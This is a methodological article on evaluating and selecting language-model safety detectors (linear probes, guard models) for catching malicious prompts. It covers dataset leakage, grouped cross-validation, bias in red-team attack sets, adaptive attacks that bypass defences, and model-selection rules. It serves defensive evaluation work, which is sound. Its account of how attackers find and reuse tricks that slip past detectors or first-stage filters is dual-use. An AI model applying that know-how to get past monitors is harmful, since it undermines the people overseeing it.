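A whole dataset can also act as a cluster, because its items share a format, a source and often a label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes on 18 datasets containing 105,000 malicious and benign prompts. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation with random folds, but 0.912 when one entire dataset was left out at a time. The share of harmful-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.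 The official test sets of six of the datasets did not reveal this drop, with an AUROC of 0.997, because they came from the same sources as the training items.

The probes had an easy shortcut, which was to recognize the dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, and a classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But part of the drop may come from differences in scale between probes. The 0.912 pools scores from probes trained on different collections, so a harmful item scored by one probe may rank below a benign item scored by another. Accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell on datasets with both classes, so the shortcut is unlikely to fully explain the drop even there.

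For choosing a recipe, the variation between datasets matters more than the average. Fomin compared probes that read the activations at different positions in the text. On HarmBench, reading at the end of the chat template gave 65% accuracy, against 43% at the end of the user's message. On a dataset of email attacks, the end of the template gave only 29%, against 71% at the end of the user's message. A developer who held out only one of these datasets for testing would have chosen a position that performed poorly on the other.

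Cunningham and colleagues found that classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of a large model had much higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the test data, which included unseen kinds of attack. Loss also depends on how confident the scores are, so this doesn't prove that the validation ranking was wrong. Still, a developer who selected on validation loss would have rejected some good detectors.

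*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it got 91.0% of the public prompts right and only 33.8% of the new ones. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* had put the Qwen3Guard family first on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy was only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

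However, around three fifths of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. A detector that passed 98% of benign prompts and caught 22% of harmful ones in both sets would have over 50% accuracy on the public set and 27% on the new one. This difference can't explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop, because its accuracies imply that it caught at least 84% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. Young suggests that the models had trained on the public benchmarks, but the new prompts may also be harder because they use business and research pretexts. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

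Young also recommends making generalisation, rather than overall accuracy, the main measure of a guard model. A developer needs to compare detectors' scores on the new prompts. The size of the drop from old prompts to new ones would be a bad basis for choosing, since a detector that is equally poor on both has no drop.

### Grouped cross-validation

Grouped cross-validation stops the leak by keeping related items together:

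1. Record a group for every item, such as its source request, and merge groups that contain near copies of each other's items.
2. Assign whole groups to the folds, keeping the folds similar in size and in their share of harmful items.
3. Run ordinary cross-validation on these folds. In each round, use only the training folds to fit everything that learns from data, including any scaling or selection of features as well as the classifier.

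If the developer uses nested cross-validation, both the inner and the outer folds need grouping. Step 1 can take some judgement. For example, Fomin treated two datasets from password-guessing games as one when leaving datasets out, because they used identical system prompts.

Step 3 matters because grouping doesn't stop other leaks. In *bioLeak*, a paper on software for detecting leaks in biomedical studies, Korkmaz (2026) simulated 40 patients with three measurements each and almost no real signal. Grouped folds gave an AUROC of 0.54, which is correctly near chance. When Korkmaz added a feature calculated from each patient's own labels, the same folds gave 0.92.

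A drawback of grouping is that each fold contains few independent units. In the running example, a fold has ten harmful and ten benign source requests. The effective sample size is just as limited with random folds, but the limit is harder to see. In Shulman's radio simulation, with an offset of 2, the 95% margin on the grouped score was 13 percentage points with two recordings per class and 3 points with 32. The random-fold scores had margins of 0.3 points or less and were wrong by more than 40 points.

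Very unequal group sizes are also a problem. The most prolific crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' dataset wrote more than 600 attacks each on average, so a fold's score could depend on which of them it contains. A cap on items per worker, like the one for tweets, would reduce this dependence.

### What will be new in use

The right group depends on the inputs the detector will receive. Hornung and colleagues give the general principle that test items should resemble the new observations the model will be applied to.

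| What will be new | What to keep in one fold |
|---|---|
| Only the wording | Nothing, so random folds are correct |
| The request | All wordings of a source request |
| The attacker | Everything by one person or program |
| The attack family | Everything made with one template or technique |

Random folds are right when future items will come from clusters already in the training data. For example, a company might want a detector that recognises rewordings of a fixed list of forbidden questions. That detector should memorise the questions, and grouped folds would give a good detector a low score.

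Most detectors will meet a mixture. If a share *w* of future items are new wordings of known requests and the rest are new requests, a candidate's expected error is

$$w\times\text{error from random folds}+(1-w)\times\text{error from grouped folds}$$

With the figures given earlier, C beats B only if *w* is above about 70%. If the two kinds of cross-validation disagree, a developer who runs both can therefore choose between the candidates by asking what the traffic looks like, which may be an easier question to answer.

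Grouping the data by request does not show how a detector handles new attackers. Grouping by attacker does, but it shows little about how the detector handles techniques that several attackers share. Anthropic separated the data for Constitutional Classifiers++, a later detection system, by red-teamer. *Checking HateCheck* (2022) used several levels at once. It fine-tuned hate-speech detectors on parts of a test suite and held out single types of test case, whole classes of them, and aspects such as the targeted group. The reason was that a model could learn the phenomena in the suite and still fail on hatred aimed at a group that the suite leaves out.

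If a red-team set combines every request with every attack template, testing on new requests and new templates together means holding out some of each. With 100 requests and 20 templates, holding out a fifth of each leaves 80 × 16 = 1,280 items for training and 20 × 4 = 80 for testing. The other 640 items share a request or a template with the training set, so they go unused in that round.

Even with careful grouping, cross-validation may not predict which model will do better on a different dataset. After Arango and colleagues added more authors, the 2017 model scored 0.784 and the 2018 model 0.758 in cross-validation without shared authors. On the third dataset, the 2018 model did better, scoring 0.541 to the 2017 model's 0.516. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) describes another cross-dataset test, using four datasets, in which macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points.

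### Attacks collected against one system

Grouping can't correct for how the attacks were found. Red-teamers look for whatever gets past the system they are testing, so their successful attacks are a sample of that system's failures. If that system's detector is one of the candidates, a comparison on those attacks will underrate it and overrate any candidate that nobody has attacked.

Suppose detector F misses 10% of attempted attacks and detector G misses 20%, and their misses have a correlation *r* of 0.3. Red-teamers make 1,000 attempts against F and the developer keeps the 100 that succeed. F misses all of them by construction. The share that G misses is

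$$e_G+r\sqrt{\frac{e_G(1-e_G)(1-e_F)}{e_F}}=0.2+0.3\times1.2=56\%$$

where *e* is each detector's miss rate on all attempts. G appears far better, although it misses twice as many attacks. If red-teamers also make 1,000 attempts against G, they get 200 more successes, and the order on the combined set is correct:

| Attacks in the set | F misses | G misses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 successes against F | 100% | 56% |
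| 300 successes, after equal effort against both | 52% | 85% |

Keeping the failed attempts too would reduce the distortion but not remove it. Attackers learn from each response, so even their failures tend to be close to F's weak points.

The developer may also train a new version of F on some of these attacks and validate it on the rest. Related items are then on both sides of the split again, and this time the leak biases the results in F's favour.

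The comparison by Cunningham and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. Their 2,500 red-team prompts came from people attacking other classifiers, without access to the probes and fine-tuned detectors being compared. A detector that resembled the attacked classifiers may still have shared more of their weaknesses than a probe did, though this is an inference from the design that the paper did not test. The researchers warn that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe reads the activations of the model that the attacker is manipulating.

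### Why finalists need fresh attacks

A balanced set of old attacks would still leave out the attacker's response to the new detector. Suppose one detector misses 1% of the attacks in a fixed set and another misses 3%. If the attacks that the first detector misses all use the same trick, an attacker who discovers it can keep using it. The second detector's misses may have nothing in common that an attacker could exploit. The first detector scores better on the fixed set but may be easier to defeat in practice. Fomin cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness.

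The same caution applies to combinations of detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a low-compute first-stage detector followed by their strongest classifier sometimes scored slightly higher than the strongest classifier alone. They note that this gain may disappear if attackers can easily find prompts that the first stage lets through, because those prompts never reach the second stage.

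A fair comparison of two finalists therefore needs equal attack effort, which involves more than an equal number of prompts:

- Both detectors should protect the same model and have thresholds that give the same false positive rate on the same benign traffic. Otherwise the one that flags more will seem more robust.
- The developer should assign attackers to the detectors at random, or have every attacker try both in random order, since people improve with practice.
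- Attackers should have the same goals, time, number of attempts and information about what the detector flagged.
- People who don't know which detector was in place should decide whether each attack succeeded, and the developer should record the failures as well.

The attackers are then the independent units, and there are rarely many of them. If 6 of 20 people beat one detector and 10 of another 20 beat the other, the success rates differ by 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 15, so the difference could easily be luck. Having the same people attack both detectors can reduce this noise. Automated attackers are cheaper, but a thousand runs of one program mostly repeat one attacker's methods.

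## The one-standard-error rule

A developer can run a fair comparison between two or three finalists but not between hundreds of candidates, so the shortlist still has to come from validation scores. Many of the gaps between those scores are noise. The best-known way to allow for this noise is the one-standard-error rule, which selects the simplest candidate whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. In the running example, the rule can select A, B or C, depending on how closely related the items are.

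### Origin in tree pruning

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone proposed the rule in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*. A classification tree sorts items by a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits. The software grows a tree with far too many splits, then removes the least useful ones step by step, which gives a sequence of smaller trees. Cross-validation estimates the error at each size.

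Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, explain why the tree with the lowest error may be a poor choice. As trees grow, the error often falls sharply, stays almost level over a wide range of sizes and then slowly rises. Which tree on the level stretch has the lowest error can be essentially random. The rule treats them all as tied:

1. Estimate every candidate's error and find the lowest.
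2. Calculate the standard error of that lowest error.
3. Add the two to get a cut-off.
4. Among the candidates at or below the cut-off, keep the simplest.

In symbols, candidate *d* stays in the running if

$$\hat e_d\le\hat e_{\min}+\mathrm{SE}(\hat e_{\min})$$

The rule uses the standard error of the candidate with the lowest error. People sometimes use each candidate's own standard error instead, a mistake that r.otasuke (2008) corrected on an R programming mailing list, citing page 80 of the 1984 book. The two versions usually give similar cut-offs. But if a developer scored some candidates on fewer items, using each candidate's own standard error would make those candidates more likely to qualify just because their scores were noisier.

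An earlier report from the Mayo Clinic, *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning*, gives the example of a simulated faulty display that shows the digits 0 to 9 with seven lights, each wrong 10% of the time, while 17 other lights flicker at random. With 200 readings, the tree with the lowest cross-validated error had 27 splits and got 62 readings wrong, with a standard error of about 6.5, so the cut-off is 68.5. A tree with nine splits got 65 wrong and a tree with eight got 101, so the rule selects the nine-split tree. Nine is also the fewest splits that can give each of the ten digits its own end point.

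The rule was meant to remove splits that depend on irrelevant variables, such as the flickering lights. Therneau and Atkinson report that it did this very reliably in simulations, and *Building a decision tree*, a textbook chapter, says Breiman and colleagues recommended it partly for this reason. The rule may be less well suited to finding the detector with the lowest error on new data.

### Three choices from the same scores

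C has the lowest measured error in the running example, 10.0%, so the cut-off depends on C's standard error. That in turn depends on the within-cluster correlation *ρ*, through the variance inflation for related items:

| ρ | C's standard error | Cut-off | Candidates within it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 points | 10.67% | C | C |
| 0.1 | 1.14 points | 11.14% | B, C | B |
| 0.3 | 1.74 points | 11.74% | B, C | B |
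| 0.5 | 2.17 points | 12.17% | A, B, C | A |

The scores are the same in every row. A developer who treats the 2,000 items as independent will deploy a fine-tuned guard model, while one who notices that they come from 100 source requests may deploy a linear probe. Both have applied the rule correctly to the standard errors they calculated.

Wrong labels push the choice in the same direction. Suppose 5% of the labels on each side are wrong at random, so that the true error rates of C and A are 5.6% and 7.8%. With correct labels and independent items, C's standard error would be 0.51 points and A would be about 4.3 standard errors behind. The wrong labels shrink the gap to 2.0 points and raise the standard error to 0.67, so A is only about 3.0 standard errors behind. The rule still selects C, but with the same true error rates it would select B at 20% contamination and A at 30%, even if all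 the items were independent.

When items are related, it also matters whether the wrong labels are scattered or grouped. Suppose C's true errors have a *ρ* of 0.5. With correct labels, the cut-off would be 7.2%, which admits B (6.4%) but not A. If the 5% of wrong labels are scattered over single wordings, the cut-off is about 11.6% and the rule still selects B. If the wrong labels instead cover all 20 wordings of some source requests, C's measured errors cluster more strongly, the cut-off rises to about 12.6%, and the rule selects A.

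### What counts as simple

The order from simple to complex is obvious for trees but often not for other models, according to the documentation for *oneSE*, a function in caret, an R package for training models. Caret orders neural networks by their number of hidden units and then by the strength of a penalty on the weights. It orders some other models in a way that the documentation describes as arguable.

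The order of A, B and C is also arguable. A linear probe has only 8,192 weights of its own, but it uses the activations of a model with 70 billion. Whether it is simpler than a guard model with seven billion weights depends on why the developer wants simplicity. If the aim is to save computation, the probe is simpler because the large model is running anyway. If the aim is a detector whose mistakes people can understand, it is less clear which is simpler. The developer should settle the order before looking at the scores, because choosing it afterwards is another way to favour the detector they prefer.

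caret also offers a variant with a fixed tolerance, which keeps the simplest candidate within some percentage of the best score. The default is 1.5%. C's accuracy is 90.0%, so the limit is 88.65%, and the choice is B (89.2%) rather than A (88.0%). The same 1.5% applied to the error instead of the accuracy would allow only 0.15 points and lead to C. A fixed tolerance has the advantage that it doesn't grow when the data get worse, but somebody has to decide what loss is acceptable.

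### A standard error from a few folds

In cross-validation, the usual standard error comes from the spread of the fold scores. With *K* folds, errors *êₖ* and average *ē*,

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat e_k-\bar e)^2}$$

The estimated standard error is rough even in the best case. If the fold scores were independent and normally distributed, its relative uncertainty would be about 1/√(2(*K* − 1)), which is 24% with ten folds and 35% with five. Suppose the true standard error in the running example is 1.74 points, so the rule should select B. With ten folds, the estimate will exceed 2.0 points about one time in five, and the developer will choose A instead.

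Random folds add a bias in the other direction. Each fold gets wordings from nearly every source request, so the fold scores are similar. Their spread gives a standard error of about 0.67 points whatever *ρ* is, and the developer chooses C. Grouped folds can reveal the extra variation.

Fold scores are also not independent, since any two training sets overlap. Chen and Yang (2021), in *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*, worked out when this does no harm. Their theorem is about regression, where the model predicts a number, although they say that similar results hold for classification. If *f* is the true relation and *f̂ₙ* is the model's estimate of it from *n* items, the bias of the usual formula becomes negligible as *n* grows, provided that

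$$E\,\lVert f-\hat f_n\rVert_4^4=o(1/n)$$

The average fourth power of the model's error has to shrink faster than 1/*n* because all the folds' models share errors that come from the training data. If a model learns slowly, these shared errors make the fold scores rise and fall together, so the spread between folds doesn't show how much the average would change with new data. If it learns quickly, most of the variation comes from the validation items, which differ from fold to fold.

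Chen and Yang illustrate this with about the simplest possible problem, estimating a constant from noisy observations. They made the learner deliberately wasteful, so that it used only *l* of the available observations. The correlation between fold scores is then of the order of

$$\frac{n/l^2}{1+n/l^2}$$

which vanishes only if *l* grows faster than √*n*. For a linear model with *p* terms, the corresponding condition is that *p* grows more slowly than √*n*. Taken as a rough guide, this isn't encouraging for probes. The square of 8,192 is 67 million, far more items than any red-team set has. But regularisation may make a probe behave like a much smaller model, and a model that fails the condition can still have a usable standard error.

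They also measured the bias in simulations with two kinds of penalised regression, the lasso, which selects variables by setting some weights to exactly zero, and ridge regression, which only shrinks the weights. For each combination of sample size, noise, number of predictors and number of folds, they generated 100 datasets and divided the average standard error from the formula by the actual standard deviation of the cross-validation error. An accurate formula would give a ratio of 1.

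| Folds | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 1.49 |

The formula was especially unreliable with two folds, often giving a standard error about twice as large as it should have been. In some settings with 20 folds, its estimate was less than half the correct size. The limited number of datasets can't explain these errors, because it would change the ratio of estimated to correct standard error by only about 7%. Chen and Yang found no obvious pattern in when the formula worked, so a developer can't correct the bias with a simple factor.

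Some software applies the rule with a standard deviation instead of a standard error. scikit-learn's *Balance model complexity and cross-validated score*, an official example for the machine-learning library, describes the one-standard-error rule correctly, but its code subtracts one standard deviation of the scores from 30 random splits. The example recognises handwritten digits after compressing each image to between 6 and 55 numbers. Using the standard deviation, the code selects 25 numbers. Dividing by √30 to get a standard error would change the selection to 45. That standard error is probably too small because the 30 splits reuse the same images, and a common correction for the overlap gives 35. A developer who copies the code will favour simple models much more strongly than the one-standard-error rule would.

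### Comparing candidates on the same items

The original rule has a more basic weakness that even a perfect standard error would not fix. It uses the uncertainty in one candidate's score, but the developer wants to know the difference between two candidates' scores, and the effect of shared hard items cancels out in that difference. Yates, Aandahl and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cross validation for model selection*, a guide for ecologists, that the original rule ignores this and can therefore select models that are too simple.

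The paired comparison looks only at items on which exactly one of the two candidates is correct. Suppose there are 120 such items for A and C. C is right on 80 of them and A on 40. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are these two counts, the difference in error and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{n_1-n_2}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_1+n_2-\frac{(n_1-n_2)^2}{n}}$$

With 2,000 items, the difference is 2.0 points and its standard error is 0.55, without adjusting for clustering. If A and C had been tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error would have been 0.99. Pairing cuts this by nearly half because the 160 items that both candidates got wrong, and the many more that both got right, no longer add noise.

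A paired version of the rule keeps the simplest candidate that trails the best one by no more than one standard error of the difference. Related items still inflate that standard error, but the correlation that matters is the one between differences:

| Within-cluster correlation of the differences | Standard error of B's gap (0.8 points) | Standard error of A's gap (2.0 points) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
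| 0 | 0.54 | 0.55 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | B |
| 0.3 | 1.39 | 1.41 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 1.77 | B |

A no longer wins in any row, and to win one it would need a correlation of about 0.65 between the differences. So A was chosen under the original rule because of uncertainty about how hard the requests were, which is weak evidence about whether A is as good as C.

Yates, Richards and Brook (2021), in *Parsimonious model selection using information theory*, had already proposed a modified rule along these lines. As the later guide describes it, each candidate *m* gets its own allowance,

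$$\sigma^{\text{adj}}_m=\sigma_{\text{best}}\sqrt{1-r_m}$$

where *σ*_best is the standard error of the best score and *rₘ* is the correlation between the best candidate's score and that of *m*. Two candidates that make nearly the same mistakes have an *r* close to 1, so even a small gap between them counts. A and C have an *r* of about 0.70, which gives an allowance of 0.37 points with independent items.

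If two scores have equal standard errors, this allowance is the standard error of the difference divided by √2, so a simple candidate must score closer to the best one to be selected. Yates and colleagues say that the two versions will often select the same model. They select different models when the differences between B and C have a correlation of 0.1, because B's allowance is then about 0.64 points instead of 0.92, so this version selects C.

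When several leading models have similar scores but their mistakes have low correlation, Yates and colleagues suggest combining them into a larger model instead of choosing one. B and C are both wrong on 150 items, so an ideal combination that was right whenever either model was right would have 7.5% error. No real combination will do that well, but the figure indicates how much combining them might help.

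Pairing doesn't remove the optimism that comes from picking the best of many candidates. If C is the best of 100 equally good guard models and A was the only linear probe tried, A's real deficit is closer to 1.25 points than to 2.0.

### Does the rule find better models?

The rule might still select good models when the standard error is poorly estimated, so Chen and Yang also compared the models it selected with those that had the lowest cross-validation error. Which models were better depended on the goal.

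The rule was usually better than the lowest-error method at identifying the relevant predictors. The researchers counted how often the lasso found exactly the right set, using only the runs in which the two methods disagreed. When the correlation between predictors faded with distance, the rule was ahead in most settings, in one case by 95 percentage points. When all predictors were equally correlated, there was practically no difference. The lowest-error method did better in a few cases, mainly when every available predictor was relevant.

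When the goal was accurate prediction, the lowest-error model was closer to the truth than the one-standard-error model in most settings, and in a few it was closer every time. Its advantage was largest when the data had little noise. With only 100 items and a lot of noise, the two methods were roughly even, and the lowest-error model was closer between 38% and 64% of the time, depending on the setting.

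Chen and Yang repeated the comparison on two real datasets, Boston house prices and gene activity in 120 rats, and split each at random 500 times. The lowest-error model predicted better than the rule's choice in 52% to 57% of the splits for the houses and 56% to 59% for the rats. On the full housing data, the lowest-error model used 11 of the 13 variables, and the rule's choice used eight. Chen and Yang conclude that the simpler models were the better choice for these datasets because they gave up so little accuracy. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to explain house prices, but a developer who only wants to catch attacks benefits from a shorter list of variables only if it makes the detector cheaper to run or more reliable on new data.

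The closest evidence for detectors, which are classifiers, comes from a master's thesis at Utrecht University. Fang (2023) simulated logistic regression, the same kind of model as a linear probe, while varying the number of predictors, the share that were pure noise, their correlation and the number of folds. The usual formula generally gave too small a standard error. Even so, the rule generally led to worse predictions on new data than the lowest-error method, and it made the lasso keep fewer of the predictors that mattered.

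This last result is compatible with Chen and Yang's because the two studies measured different things. A rule that removes more predictors will remove more relevant ones as well as more irrelevant ones. It can therefore select exactly the relevant predictors more often and still, on average, lose more of them.

The rule performed well in one part of Fang's simulations, where predictors were correlated and their effects ranged from strong to very weak. Fang recommends it for such data, and also for data with many predictors or small effects. Activation vectors have thousands of entries, many of them correlated, so the rule may suit probes too, although the simulations used neither activations nor text. Both studies used the rule to choose between stronger and weaker penalties on one type of model. They provide no direct evidence about using it to choose between a probe and a guard model, which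 differ in much more than their penalty.

### A tie is not evidence of equality

Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) warns that an observed difference between two classifiers may be due to random variation. The warning is sound, but a gap that could be random could also be real. In the paired table, at a correlation of 0.5, A's gap of 2.0 points has a 95% interval from about −1.5 to +5.5. The data are compatible both with A being slightly better than C and with A making 50% more errors than C.

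The rule always resolves this uncertainty in favour of the simpler candidate. If B's true error is two standard errors above C's, or 1.8 points with a standard error of 0.92, a developer who compares just these two with the paired rule will still choose B about one time in six. Fewer source requests would make the standard error larger and B more likely to be chosen, so a developer who wanted to justify a simpler probe could do so by collecting less data.

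Yates and colleagues acknowledge that the standard errors become unreliable when a dataset is small or the leading models have similar scores. They think this is most likely harmless when the aim is to avoid overfitting, because the error favours the simpler model. That makes sense for an ecologist who doesn't want to report a spurious effect, but when choosing a safety classifier, wrongly favouring the simpler model can mean more missed attacks.

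### When missed attacks cost more

Suppose all three candidates in the running example flag 2% of benign items. Given their overall errors, C then misses 18% of harmful items, B 19.6% and A 22%. At the earlier rate of 100 harmful conversations per million, choosing A instead of C means missing four more attacks in every million conversations. Saving the computation that C needs is probably not worth that if one of those attacks might give somebody real help with a biological weapon, but it may well be if the attacks are requests for insults.

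Apart from giving the developer a cheaper detector, the rule is meant to protect against choosing a candidate that scored well by luck. For 100 candidates, the earlier calculations put the average loss from such choices at no more than about 0.23 points if items are independent, and about 0.6 points if *ρ* is 0.3. Accepting a measured loss of 2.0 points to avoid a smaller one is a bad trade, unless there is some other reason to expect the simpler candidate to do better on new attacks than its score suggests.

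The developer can't solve this by giving missed attacks more weight. Tree software has long allowed different weights for different mistakes, and Therneau and Atkinson include them in their definition of a tree's risk. The rule works with weighted errors too, but the size of its allowance depends on the noise, which grows with the weights. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, C's standard error also becomes almost ten times as large. With independent items, the original rule would allow the miss rate to rise by about 1.3 points without the weights and 1.2 points with them.

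A safer method starts from the largest loss that the developer would accept. Medical researchers do this in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a cheaper or milder treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. The developer fixes a margin *δ* in advance and accepts the simpler candidate only if

$$\hat\Delta+1.645\times\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta)\le\delta$$

This limits the chance of accepting a candidate that is worse by more than *δ* to about 5%, if the standard error is right and the developer compares only two candidates chosen beforehand. Suppose *δ* is 3 points of overall error, which at equal false positive rates means six more misses per 100 attacks. With a correlation of 0.1 between differences, the left-hand side is 2.3 for B and 3.5 for A, so B is acceptable and A is not. With a correlation of 0.3, B's figure rises to 3.1, so the developer keeps C. Under this rule,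 noisier data make the developer more likely to keep the candidate with the lowest measured error, and a developer who wants to deploy the probe that needs less compute has to collect more source requests to show that it is good enough.

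## Complexity penalties and description length

The one-standard-error rule uses complexity only to choose among candidates with similar validation scores. Other rules add a complexity penalty to each candidate's training loss and choose the candidate with the lowest total. These rules need no validation set, which would be useful when labelled attacks are scarce. But they require a measure of complexity, and the most obvious one, the number of weights, leads to absurd choices for probes and guard models.

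### Four rules and their aims

The first two rules measure fit by log loss. If a candidate gives the correct label of item *i* a probability of *pᵢ*, its log loss is the sum of −ln *pᵢ* over all items, in units called nats. Guessing 50% every time costs 0.69 nats per item, and a correct answer given with complete confidence costs nothing. For a candidate with *k* weights and *n* training items, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

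$$\text{AIC}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i+k,\qquad \text{BIC}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i+\frac{k}{2}\ln n$$

Textbooks usually double both, which doesn't affect the ranking. The candidate with the lowest value wins.

AIC aims at good predictions. Fitting one more weight makes the training loss about half a nat too low and the loss on new data about half a nat too high, so AIC adds one nat per weight to the training loss to estimate the loss on new data. BIC aims to find the model that is most probable given the data. It approximates a model's average fit over all the values its weights might have had. *Bayesian Evidence and Minimum Description Length for Probes* explains that a simple model that fits well across much of its range can therefore beat a complex one that fits well only in a tiny part. With 2,000 items, BIC's penalty is 3.8 nats per weight, almost four times AIC's.

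Structural risk minimisation, which Vladimir Vapnik developed, uses the training error *ê* instead of log loss. It measures complexity by the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of items for which a type of model can reproduce every possible labelling. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, use a version without Vapnik's logarithmic factor, which chooses the model with the lowest value of

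$$\hat e+\frac{d}{n}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{\hat e\,n}{d}}\right)$$

The second term is roughly the furthest the training error could fall below the true error, so the sum is meant to be a guaranteed upper limit on the true error.

Minimum description length (MDL), due to Jorma Rissanen, treats learning as compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the items but only the sender has the labels. The sender first transmits a model and then whatever information the receiver still needs to recover the labels exactly. The total length in bits is

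$$L(\text{model})-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_i$$

and the rule picks the model that makes this message shortest. If the sender gives each weight only the precision that *n* items can justify, a weight costs about ½ log₂ *n* bits, which is BIC's price in other units.

### Why counting weights fails

Activation vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so an attention probe on that model has 4,096 more weights than a linear probe. With 2,000 items, the BIC penalty for these extra weights is about 15,600 nats. But going from random guesses to perfect, fully confident answers would reduce the total log loss by only 2,000 × ln 2, or about 1,390 nats. BIC would therefore favour the linear probe even if it were no better than chance and the attention probe were perfect. It would also favour a detector with no weights, which gives every request the same score, over the linear probe.

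AIC's penalty of 4,096 nats has the same result. For a linear probe with no training errors, the structural risk formula puts an upper limit of about 410% on the true error. Under BIC, 2,000 items can justify at most 364 weights, and a developer would need about 30,500 items for even a perfect probe to offset the penalty for 4,096 weights.

Collecting more data may not solve the problem, because larger probes also become more useful as data grows. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained two kinds of probe on up to a million labels. For a language model with seven billion parameters, the smaller probe read one layer at the last token and had 3,584 weights, while the larger read every layer at every token and had 100,352. On this family of models, the larger probe had lower error when labels were plentiful. With a million labels, BIC would add a penalty of about 668,000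 nats for the larger probe's extra weights. Even perfect predictions would improve on guessing by only about 693,000 nats, so BIC would choose the smaller probe despite its higher error.

The formulas for AIC and BIC assume many more items than weights, and weights that are free to take whatever values fit best. Neither assumption holds for a regularised probe. If training penalises large weights by adding *λ*/2 times the sum of their squares to the log loss, a better count is the effective degrees of freedom,

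$$\text{df}=\sum_{j}\frac{c_j}{c_j+\lambda}$$

Here *cⱼ* measures how sharply the log loss rises as the weights move away from their best values in direction *j*. The *cⱼ* are the eigenvalues of the log loss's matrix of second derivatives. A direction counts as almost one weight if the data determine it strongly, and as almost none if they hardly affect it.

Suppose *λ* is 10 and, on the 2,000 items, *c* is 90 for 50 directions, 0.1 for another 1,950 and zero for the rest. The 4,096 weights then count as about 64 parameters. The penalty is 64 nats under AIC and about 244 under BIC, and a good probe can easily save more than either out of 1,390 nats.

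This corrects the arithmetic but omits some of the complexity. The count applies to one layer and one value of *λ*, so the penalty would not increase if a developer tried 80 layers. For an attention probe, the formula is only a local approximation because the weights interact. For a guard model that starts from pretrained weights and stops training early, it is unclear which directions to count.

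### Related items make the fit look too good

Suppose ten extra weights improve the log loss by 60 nats in the running example. If we treat the 2,000 items as independent, the BIC penalty for those weights is 38 nats, so BIC favors the larger model. But with a within-cluster correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 299. Scaling the gain in proportion reduces it to about 9 nats, while the penalty falls to 28.5, so BIC favors the smaller model. AIC also switches to the smaller model, although its penalty is only 10 nats.

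Scaling the gain this way is approximate because the 299 comes from the correlation between errors, and gains in log loss may cluster more or less than errors do. For example, all 60 nats could come from a single source request if the larger model gained 3 nats on each of that request's 20 wordings.

Correcting only BIC's penalty would be a mistake, because BIC would then compare the full 60-nat improvement in fit with a penalty of 28.5 nats, making the larger model look even better than before. Shen and González (2021), in *Bayesian Information Criterion for Linear Mixed-effects Models*, replace *n* in BIC with an effective sample size, but for models whose measure of fit already accounts for the clusters.

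Statisticians also disagree about which sample size to use in the penalty. *Model Selection in Linear Mixed Models* (2013) gives a formula by Jones that, for clusters of equal size, divides the number of items by the variance inflation, which gives 299 here. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) describes another version that uses the total number of items for effects shared by all clusters and the number of clusters for effects that vary between them. For ten weights, the penalty is 38 nats if the sample size is 2,000 items and 23 nats if it is 100 clusters. According to the 2013 review, an effective sample size of this kind depends on an arbitrary choice of prior and isn't intrinsic to the problem.

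### Control tasks

Researchers who study what language models know have their own reason to distrust complex probes. When a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the model's activations may already encode parts of speech, or the probe may have learned the task itself. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) calls this the problem of "classifier knowledge". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test:

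1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping the tags about as common as the real ones.
2. Label each occurrence of a word with its random tag, whatever the context.
3. Train the same type of probe on these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising words. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's 0.1-point gain on the real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise.

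Reducing the network to ten hidden units raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, didn't help, although Hewitt and Liang describe it as the most popular way to regularise probes.

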